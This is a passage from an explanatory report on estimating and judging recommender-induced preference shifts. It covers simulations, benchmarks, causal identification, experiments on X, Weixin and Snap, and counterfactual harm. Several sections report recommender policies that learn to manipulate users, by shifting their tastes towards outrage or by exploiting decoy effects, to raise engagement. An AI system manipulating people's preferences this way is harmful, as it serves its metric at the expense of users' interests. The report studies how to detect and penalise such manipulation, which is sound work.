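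The team trained the learned model on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated records, each ten steps long, and checked its predictions on the other 2,500. They scored each policy by the total value of the items users picked, averaged over 1,000 runs, using three different sets of preferences to value the items. In the table, "true" scores use the simulation's actual rules, and "estimated" scores use the learned model. The penalised policy's training objective weighted all three valuations equally.

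| Policy | Scores | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random slates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | True | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | True | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon | Estimated | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | True | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | Estimated | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

Under users' current preferences, the long-horizon policy scores almost a third higher than the myopic one. But the same items would have had no value under the preferences users arrived with, and slightly negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random slates. A platform that measures engagement has only the first score, so it would launch the policy. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%, but it produced picks that had positive value under all three sets of preferences.

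The learned model got the signs wrong, estimating that users with either set of safe preferences would have mildly liked the long-horizon policy's items when they would actually have been indifferent or worse. The true distance from initial preferences is $7.49 - (-0.08) = 7.57$, but the estimate is $5.58 - 1.28 = 4.30$. For preferences under random slates, the true distance is 8.58 and the estimate is 3.53, which misses more than half of it. By these estimates, the long-horizon policy looks about as harmless as the myopic policy really was, whose true distances were 3.72 and 3.70.

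Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the model still ranked the policies correctly, and it did so for the comparison they cared about most, between penalised and unpenalised policies. They trained both long-horizon policies twice, once on the simulated users themselves and once inside the learned model. Each time, the penalised policy had a higher sum of the three estimated scores than the unpenalised one, as it did with the true scores. The true gaps were large, about 10 and 12 points. The true sums for the two penalised policies, 16.05 and 15.52, differed by only about half a point, and the model ranked these two in the wrong order, with estimates of 14.87 and 15.15.

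A platform could therefore use such a model to choose between two candidate policies that differ a lot, but it would be unwise to rely on it to flag unsafe policies. A rule that flagged any policy with a negative score under users' initial preferences would have missed the policy that shifted users the most here. A low estimated distance is weak evidence that a policy is safe, particularly if the policy is unlike anything in the training data.

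The training data is a likely cause of the error. Half the records came from a policy that showed random slates 80% of the time, and the other half came from one that switched at random between slates dominated by different topics. Unlike either of these, the long-horizon policy pushed users steadily in one direction. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates can be less accurate when a new policy differs strongly from those in the data.

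Results would probably be worse on real logs, which contain few long runs of random slates. The main test also assumed the correct choice rule. With a somewhat wrong rule, the estimates of preferences were nearly as good, but they got worse as the error grew. The model's predictions of choices also got worse, which a platform could notice. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, not just on what they expect from a feed, so learning how preferences change might take far more, and more varied, data.

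### Giving a policy no credit for changing people

Estimates of what a user would have preferred can also be used in training, where small errors matter less. Farquhar and colleagues give the general theory behind this use. Showing a user a clip can lead to clicks along two paths. She may like the clip, or the clip may change what she likes so that she clicks more on later items. A path-specific objective counts only the effect along the first path.

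To compute it, one takes the action $a$ that the policy is considering and works out the total reward as if her preferences had instead developed as they would have under some default action $\bar a$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\pi$ is the policy for later steps, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is her preferences under the default. Suppose a recommender must choose one clip for today, and the default is a random clip. The figures in this invented example are expected clicks.

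| Clip shown today | Today | Tomorrow, with her actual preferences | Tomorrow, with default preferences | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A policy trained on ordinary totals shows her the outrage clip because, although she likes it less than the repair clip today, it makes her easier to please tomorrow. The path-specific objective does not count that later gain, so a policy trained on it shows her the repair clip.

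The objective needs a default for the same reason an induced shift needs a comparison condition. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a trusted policy the most principled choice. For designers who cannot simulate one well enough, they suggest using a drift rule or frozen preferences instead.

The designer also has to decide what to protect. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. In their simulation, they treated users' preferences as delicate, but not loyalty, meaning how often each kind of user came back. The recommender could still win loyalty by making good recommendations, and loyalty changed about as fast as it did under ordinary training. The method did little harm to accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding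 what counts as delicate is ethically complicated.

The path-specific objective changes only the agent's incentives. In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but someone is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes, while the path-specific objective produces one that takes the long path. But if the agent happens to push the person in through a random action, it then takes the short path, which is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues think this behavior is often what we want. A recommender with the same objective that started each decision from the user's present preferences would keep showing outrage-provoking content to someone it had accidentally drawn to it.

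A policy with no incentive to change people's preferences can still change them a great deal. If the outrage clip in the table got 0.6 clicks today instead of 0.4, its path-specific total would be 1.1, and the recommender would show it simply because the user likes it. Her preferences would change just as much as if the clip had been chosen to change them. The method therefore makes people safe only if their preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that they are unlikely to go wrong unless something deliberately pushes them. The researchers suggest that political views might be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. Stability is hard to show, though a single counterexample is enough to disprove it. Their example of instability is a person who would be radicalised by the content he finds most interesting. Their simulated users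 were also unstable. Seeing a topic always made them keener on it, so an accurate recommender, which showed them the same topics repeatedly, sped up the drift even though it had no incentive to.

Experiments generally cannot estimate the path-specific total beyond a single step. Suppose today's clip affects whether a user comes back tomorrow. If she comes back, she clicks more, which the objective counts, but she also sees more of the feed, which changes her preferences, an effect the objective leaves out. We would need to observe someone who came back for the purpose of counting her clicks, but whose preferences are those of a person who saw the default clip and perhaps stayed away. An experiment can show people one clip or the other and record what follows, but it cannot produce this mixture. In a simulation, a researcher can set the preferences by hand. With real people, a researcher needs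 further assumptions about how the unobserved influences on them are related, and even then may get only a range of possible values.

By definition, the path-specific objective keeps chance events in a user's life the same under the real action and the default, so the friend who taught her chess would appear in both. That makes it a strict individual counterfactual, unlike the average that Carroll and colleagues compute. But in practice, Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing the default preferences from a probability distribution, so the friend may again be missing from the default.

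### Scoring algorithms for manipulation

A researcher who writes the simulated users does not need to infer their initial preferences. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) built the Mirror benchmark on this idea in *Understanding or Manipulation*. Before any recommendations, each simulated user scored every item separately, so neither earlier items nor neighbours on a slate could affect the score. The team then trained recommendation algorithms on data from several starting policies and let each algorithm interact with the users.

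The benchmark has two measures. The Manipulation Score captures cases in which users click more, but a smaller share of their clicks goes to items they favoured at the start. Preference Shift is the long-term change in users' own preferences, apart from the influence of any particular slate. Zhu and colleagues applied these measures in four simulated settings, two with hand-written rules for user behaviour and two with behaviour learned from data.

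Algorithms that got more clicks generally manipulated more. Among those that fill a single slate, rerankers, which account for how the items on a slate affect one another, manipulated most. In a case study, one had learned to exploit the fact that people are more likely to choose an item just after seeing a similar but worse one. This raises clicks without changing what anyone prefers, so the benchmark's separate measure of preference shifts is useful. Among algorithms that use a user's history, those that responded to recent behaviour shifted preferences more.

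Algorithms also tended to be more manipulative when a more manipulative policy had collected their training data, and the more powerful algorithms were more sensitive to this. So a platform that replaces a manipulative recommender may carry over some of the manipulation if it trains the new one on the old one's logs.

A falling share of favourites is an imperfect sign of manipulation. Suppose a user makes 10 clicks under one algorithm, 8 of them on favourites, and 15 under another, 9 of them on favourites. The share drops from 80% to 60%, but with the second algorithm she has found one more thing she already liked, and perhaps several she is glad to have discovered. Because the benchmark uses initial preferences as its standard, even a welcome new taste counts against the algorithm.

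### Rules of change from psychology

The results of all these simulations depend on the rule for how simulated users change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that such rules should come from effects psychologists have found in people. They turn three of these effects into equations, where $\pi_t$ now stands for a user's preferences instead of a policy, and $v_t$ stands for the item she sees.

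The first effect, mere exposure, is that people tend to like what they have seen often:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma (v_t - \pi_t).$$

Each time the user sees an item, her preferences move a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward it. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and she sees the same kind of item ten times, about 35% of the original gap is left.

Under operant conditioning, an item that is better than the user has come to expect draws her preferences towards it, and a disappointing one pushes them away. Under hedonic adaptation, her preferences drift back to a fixed personal baseline whatever she sees.

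These rules imply very different preferences for a user without a recommender. Under hedonic adaptation alone, preferences end up the same whatever the feed shows, so the long-run induced shift is zero for any recommender and any comparison condition. Under mere exposure, a feed that keeps showing sport turns the user into a sports fan. Carroll and colleagues use random slates to approximate life without a recommender. Under mere exposure, these slates push the user's preferences in all directions, and in the simulations preferences ended up scattered around the centre, with no strong taste for anything. If people work like this, random slates would erase the interests a user arrived with, and using them as the baseline would count tastes the recommender had only preserved as tastes it had created.

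Laboratory studies have found that repetition can increase liking or reduce it, so they don't show which rule is right. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing of product images with a given shape raised people's rating of that shape by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In contrast, liking for a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and liking for paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These studies also lasted seconds or minutes, not a year.

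Platform data could help, because the rules predict different patterns in ratings. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady even as her feed moves to new topics. Under operant conditioning, they should swing as she gets keen on something, comes to expect too much of it and grows bored. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such swings in the psychological literature and say this may be a weakness of their equation. They did not test any of the three rules on data from a real recommender.

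They also criticise the user model in Carroll and colleagues' test, in which people move towards more convenient preferences. The model comes from an economic theory, and Carroll and colleagues don't discuss whether people behave this way with recommenders. The objection is fair against the test but less so against the method, which tries to learn from data how preferences change and could in principle learn a different rule.

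One of their simulations shows that the usual metrics can fail to reveal preference shifts. They gave simulated users the mere-exposure rule and built a recommender that deliberately shifts preferences by showing only items in the direction a user's preferences have just been moving. This recommender could achieve both higher engagement and more diverse consumption than a standard one that balances popular picks against variety, though it did worse when users' preferences were fixed. A platform that checked only engagement and diversity could therefore choose the recommender that was deliberately changing its users' preferences.

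### Language models as stand-ins

A researcher can simulate the user with a language model instead of equations. The model receives a description of a person and what she has watched so far, then picks from each new slate. The AI agents proposed in 2026 for auditing platforms work similarly. A language model can react to what a video is about, unlike the users on Carroll and colleagues' circle. But its rule for how preferences change is harder to inspect than an equation, because it is hidden inside the model.

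The easiest test of a simulated user is whether it predicts real people's next clicks. Passing this test is little evidence that it captures preference change, since a model that assumes fixed tastes could also do well. A harder test is whether it responds to unfamiliar slates as people do. The Netflix demand model did fairly well on a test of this kind, but it kept tastes fixed.

Testing whether simulated people *change* as real people do requires an experiment that assigned real people to different feeds and measured them afterwards. The 2023 experiment on X would be a good target. As in that experiment, the political attitudes of simulated users with the right histories should move when the algorithm is turned on and hardly move when it is turned off. If they don't, the simulation is wrong about carry-over, however well it predicts clicks. The simulation would probably have to include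 whom people follow as well as what they read. Researchers would also need a language model trained before the results came out, since a later one might simply repeat them.

Passing this test would support simulations of about seven weeks. To check a simulated year without a recommender, starting from the first day, researchers would need to survey people who have lived through such a year, or at least a group like Twitter's 1%.

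## What the data cannot settle

Adding users helps when a study has too few to answer a question, but it doesn't help when two different accounts of what the recommender did would produce exactly the same records. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand would fix its value. Much of what people want to know about the preference shifts that recommenders induce is not identified, for many of the same reasons in experiments, logs and simulations.

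### Almost nobody without a recommender

To estimate what users would prefer without a recommender, a researcher needs to observe similar people who don't have one. This requirement is called overlap. For every kind of user $x$ in the study, some must have the recommender and some must not:

$$0 < P(\text{recommender} \mid X = x) < 1.$$

Large platforms offer little basis for comparing people who use a recommender with people who don't, since most stay on the default feed and those who leave it are unusual. X in 2023 was better than most, because about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used the chronological feed. To check whether these people differed from the rest in ways that affected the results, the researchers used everything in their first survey to predict which feed each person had started on. The experiment's effects varied with the feed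 people had actually used, but not with this prediction. Traits the survey didn't measure could still explain that variation.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from a log without overlap. Suppose 99% of users have the recommender, and 40% of them pick an outrage clip from a test slate. The other 1% have avoided the recommender, and 20% of them pick the clip. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 20 percentage points. But if we assume nothing about why people avoided the recommender, we can only put bounds on its effect. If everyone had it, between 39.6% and 40.6% would pick the clip, depending on what the 1% would do. If nobody had it, the share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.2%, depending on what the 99% would do. The effect is therefore between −59.6 and +40.4 points.

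*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that for a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Ten times as many users would make the 40% and the 20% more precise but would not narrow the range. If a lottery had kept the same 1% off the recommender, however, their 20% would estimate what all users would do without it, and the effect would be 20 points, give or take sampling error.

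Unless users are randomly assigned to have a recommender or go without one, a researcher can restrict the study to kinds of users who appear in both groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to people who might plausibly have gone without a recommender, who may not be the users people worry about.

### When clicks shape the next slate

A recommender responds to clicks that its earlier slates helped to produce. Medical researchers are familiar with this kind of feedback. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV treatment before 2016, when doctors started therapy once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The therapy then raised the count, which influenced later treatment decisions. Clicks in a recommender's logs play the same role as the cell count.

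Suppose a platform randomly gives half of its new users a feed full of outrage clips for a month ($A_1 = 1$) and the other half a mild feed ($A_1 = 0$). By the end of the month, 60% of the outrage group and 20% of the mild group have clicked on many outrage clips ($L = 1$). The recommender then takes over. It gives a second month of outrage ($A_2 = 1$) to 80% of the keen clickers and 20% of everyone else. Finally, all users choose from the same test slate, and their chance of picking an outrage clip depends on their earlier clicks and their second month:

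| Clicks in the first month | Mild second month | Outrage second month |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Many | 0.5 | 0.6 |

We want to know how two months of outrage change this chance compared with two mild months. A researcher with the log could calculate the change in three ways.

| Method | Two months of outrage | Two mild months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups directly | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
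| Compare users with the same clicks, then average | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Follow each feed forward from the start | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Only the last estimate is right. The direct comparison is too high because the recommender gave the second month of outrage mostly to people who were already keen. Adjusting for clicks, the usual remedy, makes the estimate too low. The first month of outrage had its effect by making people click more, so comparing users with the same clicks removes that effect. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* makes the same point about ordinary regression in studies of brain development.

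Adjusting for clicks can also mislead, because users with the same clicks can have started with different tastes. Among users who click a lot, those whose feeds were mild in the first month probably arrived with a taste for outrage, while many of the others acquired it from the feed. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes this problem in a diabetes trial, where both earlier treatment and unmeasured risk factors influenced the blood-sugar readings that a researcher would adjust for.

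The correct calculation uses the g-formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]\; P(l \mid a_1).$$

It weights each level of clicks by how common that level is among users who got the first-month feed in question, not among all users as ordinary adjustment does. For two months of outrage, it gives $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$.

The formula needs an assumption at each step. The first feed must be unrelated to what users would go on to prefer under either sequence of feeds, which the lottery ensures here. Among users with the same first feed and the same clicks, the second feed must be unrelated to it as well. In symbols,

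$$Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y(a_1,a_2) \perp A_2 \mid A_1 = a_1, L.$$

There must also be overlap at every step, so that some keen clickers get a mild second month and some reluctant ones get outrage.

Adjusting incorrectly for such loops can hide an effect completely. In a made-up cohort in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, ordinary adjustment gives a risk of 0.59 for people who were never exposed, and the cohort's figures imply the same risk for people who were always exposed. The g-formula gives 0.66 for the never exposed and 0.48 for the always exposed. In real data, *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* compares estimates with and without proper adjustment for these loops in 16 studies, and in three of them the estimate changed direction.

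The second assumption is easier to meet for recommenders than for doctors, because a recommender can use only the data it has, while a doctor may act on an impression that never reaches the notes. In Sharma and colleagues' causal model, a user's original preferences are unobserved, but they affect her recommendations only through the training data. A platform that saved everything the recommender used could therefore come close to meeting the assumption, though it still would not know why she opened the app on some evenings and not on others.

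Overlap is harder to get because it has to hold for a whole sequence of slates. If a platform shows a random slate 5% of the time, a user has a 1 in 400 chance of getting two in a row and about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of getting five, so no log contains a year of random slates that occurred by chance.

### A control group in a world the recommender made

A recommender influences a user's friends, the creators and the catalogue, so it still affects a user who doesn't have it. In the outrage example, the user's chance of picking the clip was 0.45 with the recommender and 0.38 with a chronological feed. If the chance would have been 0.30 with a chronological feed on a platform where nobody had ever had a recommender, an experiment that moved a few scattered users to a chronological feed would measure a shift of 0.07, about half of the full 0.15.

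Nobody has measured this gap for preferences, but several platforms have found signs of similar gaps in engagement. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied an experiment on a recommender with millions of users. Some countries got an algorithm that favoured recently published content, but people in the other countries also watched more recent content, especially where their viewing had previously overlapped with viewing in the treated countries. This is probably because both algorithms learned from the same data, so clicks in one country changed recommendations in another. Brennan and colleagues call this symbiosis bias. They acknowledge that their comparison of countries before and during the experiment isn't fully rigorous evidence.

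Shared data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, compare a greedy algorithm, which always shows whatever has done best so far, with one that also tries unfamiliar items. Alone, the greedy algorithm can get stuck on a mediocre item forever. In a joint test, it learns from the exploring algorithm's experiments without having the failures count against it, so it scores higher. This is a mathematical result about simplified recommenders, but it suggests a check. The platform can gradually give the apparent winner more traffic. If overall performance falls, that winner is probably the worse algorithm.

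A control group with a chronological feed avoids this problem, because its feed doesn't learn from anyone's clicks, but it doesn't avoid competition for attention. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured that competition on the Chinese short-video platform Weixin Channels, which was testing a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video to show. The researchers split viewers and creators into three separate worlds for eight days, with about a million videos in total. One used the new algorithm, one used the old, and in the third each algorithm handled half of the creators.

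In the mixed world, videos under the new algorithm received 56% of the views instead of 50%, so they averaged about 27% more views than videos under the old algorithm (56/44). With a fixed number of promotional slots, this average gain would disappear once every video was under the new algorithm. The two sets of videos also reached different kinds of viewers. For one of three engagement outcomes, the ordinary comparison in the mixed world showed a significant benefit, while the comparison between the separate worlds showed significant harm.

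Zhan and colleagues corrected most of this bias with a model of how the algorithm chooses among competing videos, and their estimates were then close to those from the separate worlds. This worked because the platform knows how its algorithm chooses. To correct a measured preference shift in the same way, researchers would need a comparable model of how friends talk and how creators decide what to make.

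Creators also respond slowly, and perhaps only to changes that affect many viewers. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias of a test as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho) = \tau_{\exp}(\rho) - \tau^{*},$$

where $\tau_{\exp}(\rho)$ is the effect measured when a share $\rho$ of users has the new system and $\tau^{*}$ is the effect of giving it to everyone. At the games platform Roblox, tests of a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect, but engagement rose after launch, possibly because creators redesigned their images to suit it. The paper gives no figures for this case, and other things may have changed after the launch, so it is weak evidence of how large the bias can be.

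The standard remedy is to separate the groups completely, as on Weixin, but separation changes what people see. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Snap by dividing users into isolated groups with identical algorithms. Viewers who could see new and little-known posts from 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on such posts, and finished 19.0% fewer of them, than viewers who could see them from 70%. In a smaller group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower. Creators in isolated groups also posted slightly less. Effects on the whole feed were far smaller, since established content made up for much of the loss.

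If two groups are equally isolated, most of this loss cancels out when we compare them. But the result describes a platform with a smaller catalogue, where people may develop different tastes. Larger groups help only up to a point. In Shen and colleagues' model, keeping a share $p$ of creators reduces engagement by about $1 - p^{1/\alpha}$, and they estimate from their data that $\alpha$ is 9.2 for finishing a post. To keep the loss below 5%, each group would need at least $0.95^{9.2}$, or 62%, of all users and creators, and two separate groups can't both be that large.

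Separating existing communities, such as countries, keeps more of each catalogue intact, because people within a community already watch similar things. It works less well when viewing overlaps between communities, as it did in Brennan and colleagues' experiment. Another design gives everyone one algorithm and then the other, but it can't be used to study preferences, because the first algorithm's effects on them carry over into the second period.

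### Seven weeks and several years

People use a platform for years, but experiments rarely last more than a few months. The experiment on X measured political attitudes once after the switch, about seven weeks in, and found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations. That single measurement cannot show whether the shift was building steadily, had happened in the first two weeks and then stopped, or was about to fade. If it kept building at the same rate, it would reach about 0.89 standard deviations after a year.

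Among participants who were on the algorithmic feed from the start and stayed on it, 23.4% called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who had switched to it seven weeks earlier. For negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky, the figures were 41.0% and 40.9%. If the two groups had started out alike, this would suggest that most of the shift happens within weeks, much as people's willingness to click on Google's ads approached a new level. But the groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so the similar figures may be a coincidence.

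Several measurements during the study would help distinguish these patterns, though they couldn't show what happens in the third year. A longer study would lose participants. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (Vikström, Ridder and Weidner, 2017) shows that, in general, random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. Once people drop out of the groups at different rates, the data give only a range for the long-run effects.

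On X, 22.7% of the participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues checked whether this difference mattered using Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus respondents from the group that kept more people. It estimates the effect once with the highest scorers removed and once with the lowest scorers removed, which gives a range. Their conclusions held because the surplus was small. If a three-year study kept 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the method would remove a third of the respondents left in the larger group, and the range would probably be too wide to be useful.

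### How many people moved?

Even a perfect experiment doesn't show how many people a recommender affected, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains this for treatments in general.

The data do limit the possibilities, though. Among the X users who began on the chronological feed, 19.6% of those kept there and 25.2% of those switched called the Trump investigations unacceptable. In principle there are four kinds of user:

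- a share $a$ would hold this view on either feed
- a share $b$ would hold it only on the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm moves them towards it
- a share $c$ would hold it only on the chronological feed, so the algorithm moves them away from it
- a share $d$ would not hold it on either feed

The experiment gives two equations, because random assignment makes each group representative of all these users:

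$$a + c = 0.196, \qquad a + b = 0.252.$$

Subtracting them gives $b - c = 0.056$. We therefore know how many more people moved towards the view than away from it, but not how many moved in total. That depends on $a$, which can't be negative and can't exceed 0.196. Since $b = 0.252 - a$ and $c = 0.196 - a$, each possible value of $a$ implies a different history:

| Would hold the view on either feed | Moved towards it | Moved away from it | Would hold it on neither feed |
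|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6% | 5.6% | 0% | 74.8% |
| 10.0% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 65.2% |
| 0% | 25.2% | 19.6% | 55.2% |

The experiment would produce the same results in all three cases. The share who moved towards the view is between 5.6% and 25.2%, and the share who moved away is between 0 and 19.6%. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that such bounds are the tightest possible without further information. The figures are also subject to sampling error. Gauthier and colleagues give the difference as 5.5 points before rounding, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.2, so the lower bound of 5.6% could be well off. "Moved" here refers to the effect of being told to use a particular feed, and not everyone used the feed they were told to.

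If the algorithm moved nobody away from the view, the answer is exactly 5.6%. This assumption, called monotonicity, could be false. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, which makes the assumption seem plausible, but it also raised the share of posts by liberal activists from 12.9% to 16.1% and favoured activists from each user's own side. Some Democrats could therefore have seen more defences of the investigations and become less likely to call them unacceptable.

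Information about users can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose that 20% of users are strong Trump supporters, and that 80% of them hold the view on the chronological feed and 90% on the algorithmic one. Among the other users, the shares are 4.5% and 9%. These invented figures match the overall 19.6% and 25.2%. At most 10% of the supporters can have moved away, because only 10% of them lack the view on the algorithmic feed. At most 4.5% of the others can have, because no more than that held it on the chronological feed. The share who moved away is therefore at most

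$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.045 = 0.056.$$

The upper bound falls from 19.6% to 5.6%, and the share who moved towards the view is at most 11.2%. A characteristic narrows the bounds this much only if it predicts people's answers well. The best predictor would probably be people's answers to the same question before the experiment, but the X team asked about the investigations only afterwards.

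The bounds apply only to groups. Someone who switched to the algorithmic feed and calls the investigations unacceptable might have thought so anyway.

### Ranges, and how far to trust them

A researcher who reports "5.6% of users changed their minds" has assumed monotonicity, whether or not the report mentions it. It is more honest to show how the answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about the X users | Moved towards the view | Moved away from it |
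|---|---|---|
| Random assignment only | 5.6% to 25.2% | 0% to 19.6% |
| At most 3% moved away | 5.6% to 8.6% | 0% to 3% |
| Nobody moved away | 5.6% | 0% |

Readers can then choose the row they find believable, and they don't need statistics to do so. Someone who thinks the algorithm pushed a few Democrats the other way might accept the middle row.

Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to unmeasured differences between groups. Instead of assuming that there are none, the researcher calculates how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. Take the invented log in which 40% of recommender users and 20% of those who avoided it picked the outrage clip. Some people may love drama, and be more likely to pick the clip on any feed. If a share $p_1$ of recommender users and a share $p_0$ of avoiders are like this, and it raises their chance of picking the clip by $\delta$, the comparison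 is off by

$$\delta\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, a love of drama would have to raise the chance by 50 percentage points to explain the whole 20-point gap. If it raised the chance by 20 points, the recommender's effect would still be 12 points. A critic therefore has to argue for a particular size of $\delta$, not just point out that the groups might differ.

The result depends on which differences the researcher thought to include. This calculation accounts for a trait people had before they used the recommender, but not for what their friends saw or what creators made. A wide range can also be frustrating for a regulator or a court that has to make a decision. But if a report gives one precise number when the data allow many, the precision came from an assumption, and the people who have to act on the number should be able to see that assumption.

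### Data that only platforms have

Some of these ranges are wide because of what platforms record and which users they compare. These ranges could become much narrower, and three kinds of data would help most.

| Data | What it would help with | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A random group of new users kept off the recommender and surveyed every year | Overlap, feedback over time and duration | Effects through friends, creators and the catalogue |
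| The probability of showing each item, and the data the recommender used to choose it | Feedback over a few slates | Long sequences, and why people open the app |
| Which communities got which version, and how much their viewing overlaps | Interference within communities | Creators who work for the whole platform |

A group kept off the recommender from sign-up is the most valuable, because a single random assignment covers the whole year. The analysis doesn't have to adjust for clicks along the way, and a user's chance of a year without the recommender is, say, 1% rather than the tiny product of hundreds of daily probabilities. The held-out group doesn't have to be large, since about 1,600 survey answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations. A platform with a million new users a year could get that many from a 1% held-out group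 if one in six answered, though it would also have to track who had left.

Display probabilities are easier to collect, since a recommender that includes some randomness could record them as it runs. Outside researchers could use them to estimate how a different slate would have changed a user's next few choices. Without these probabilities, they have to guess why one user saw a clip and a similar user didn't.

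Cluster data would be the most expensive to produce, because the platform has to run different feeds in whole communities for long enough to affect tastes. But many platforms already test new features in one country before another. If they published the dates and countries of these tests, and how much viewing overlaps between each pair of countries, researchers could check whether tastes also changed in countries that didn't yet have the feature.

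In all three cases, a short, inexpensive survey at sign-up would add a lot. It would record what people wanted before the recommender had shown them anything, which no later data can recover. It would also supply the kind of predictor that narrows the bounds on how many people's preferences changed.

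## Judging whether a measured shift is a harm

Even if a platform kept a random group of new users off its recommender for years and published a precise estimate of the average shift in preferences, we could still disagree about whether the recommender had harmed anyone.

### Worse off than otherwise

On the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ a default action to compare it with, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome, and $U$ the person's utility, a number for how good things are for her. The harm is

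$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

We start from what actually happened to her, consider each outcome $y^*$ that might have followed the default, and count only those that would have been better for her.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Survival is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. Its expected harm is therefore 10 percentage points, while the first treatment's is zero. A trial would show the same 30-point gain in survival for both, because the average effect is the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 30 − 0 for the first and 40 − 10 for the second.

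Experiments on recommenders have the same limit, and choosing a different outcome for the system to maximise doesn't remove the problem. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on outcomes, such as engagement or user ratings, will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even after the system is retrained. They suggest subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the objective. In their model of a psychiatric drug, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

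To apply the formula to a shift in preferences, we have to supply $\bar a$ and $U$. The default action is the comparison condition. If we judge harm by what people want, the utility function comes from the reference preferences. Richens and colleagues leave the default to whoever uses the formula, and they assume that each person has one utility function. A recommender may give her a different one. With invented scores for the guitarist's evenings, the two functions give opposite verdicts:

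| Whose tastes score the evenings | Live chess | Guitar | Verdict on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guitarist he would have remained | 3 | 8 | Harm of 5 |
| The chess fan he has become | 9 | 2 | Benefit of 7 |

We could also use each man's score for his own evening. The comparison is then 9 to 8, which makes the shift a slight benefit, provided that a point means the same to both men.

### What a user may expect

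The simple account of harm seems too broad. A feed that never shows a user a documentary series she would have loved leaves her worse off than a better feed would have, and we can always imagine a better feed. Most people would say the platform failed to benefit her rather than harmed her.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with this by adding a default utility $d$, a level of well-being that serves as a reference point. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

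- her utility is below $d$
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

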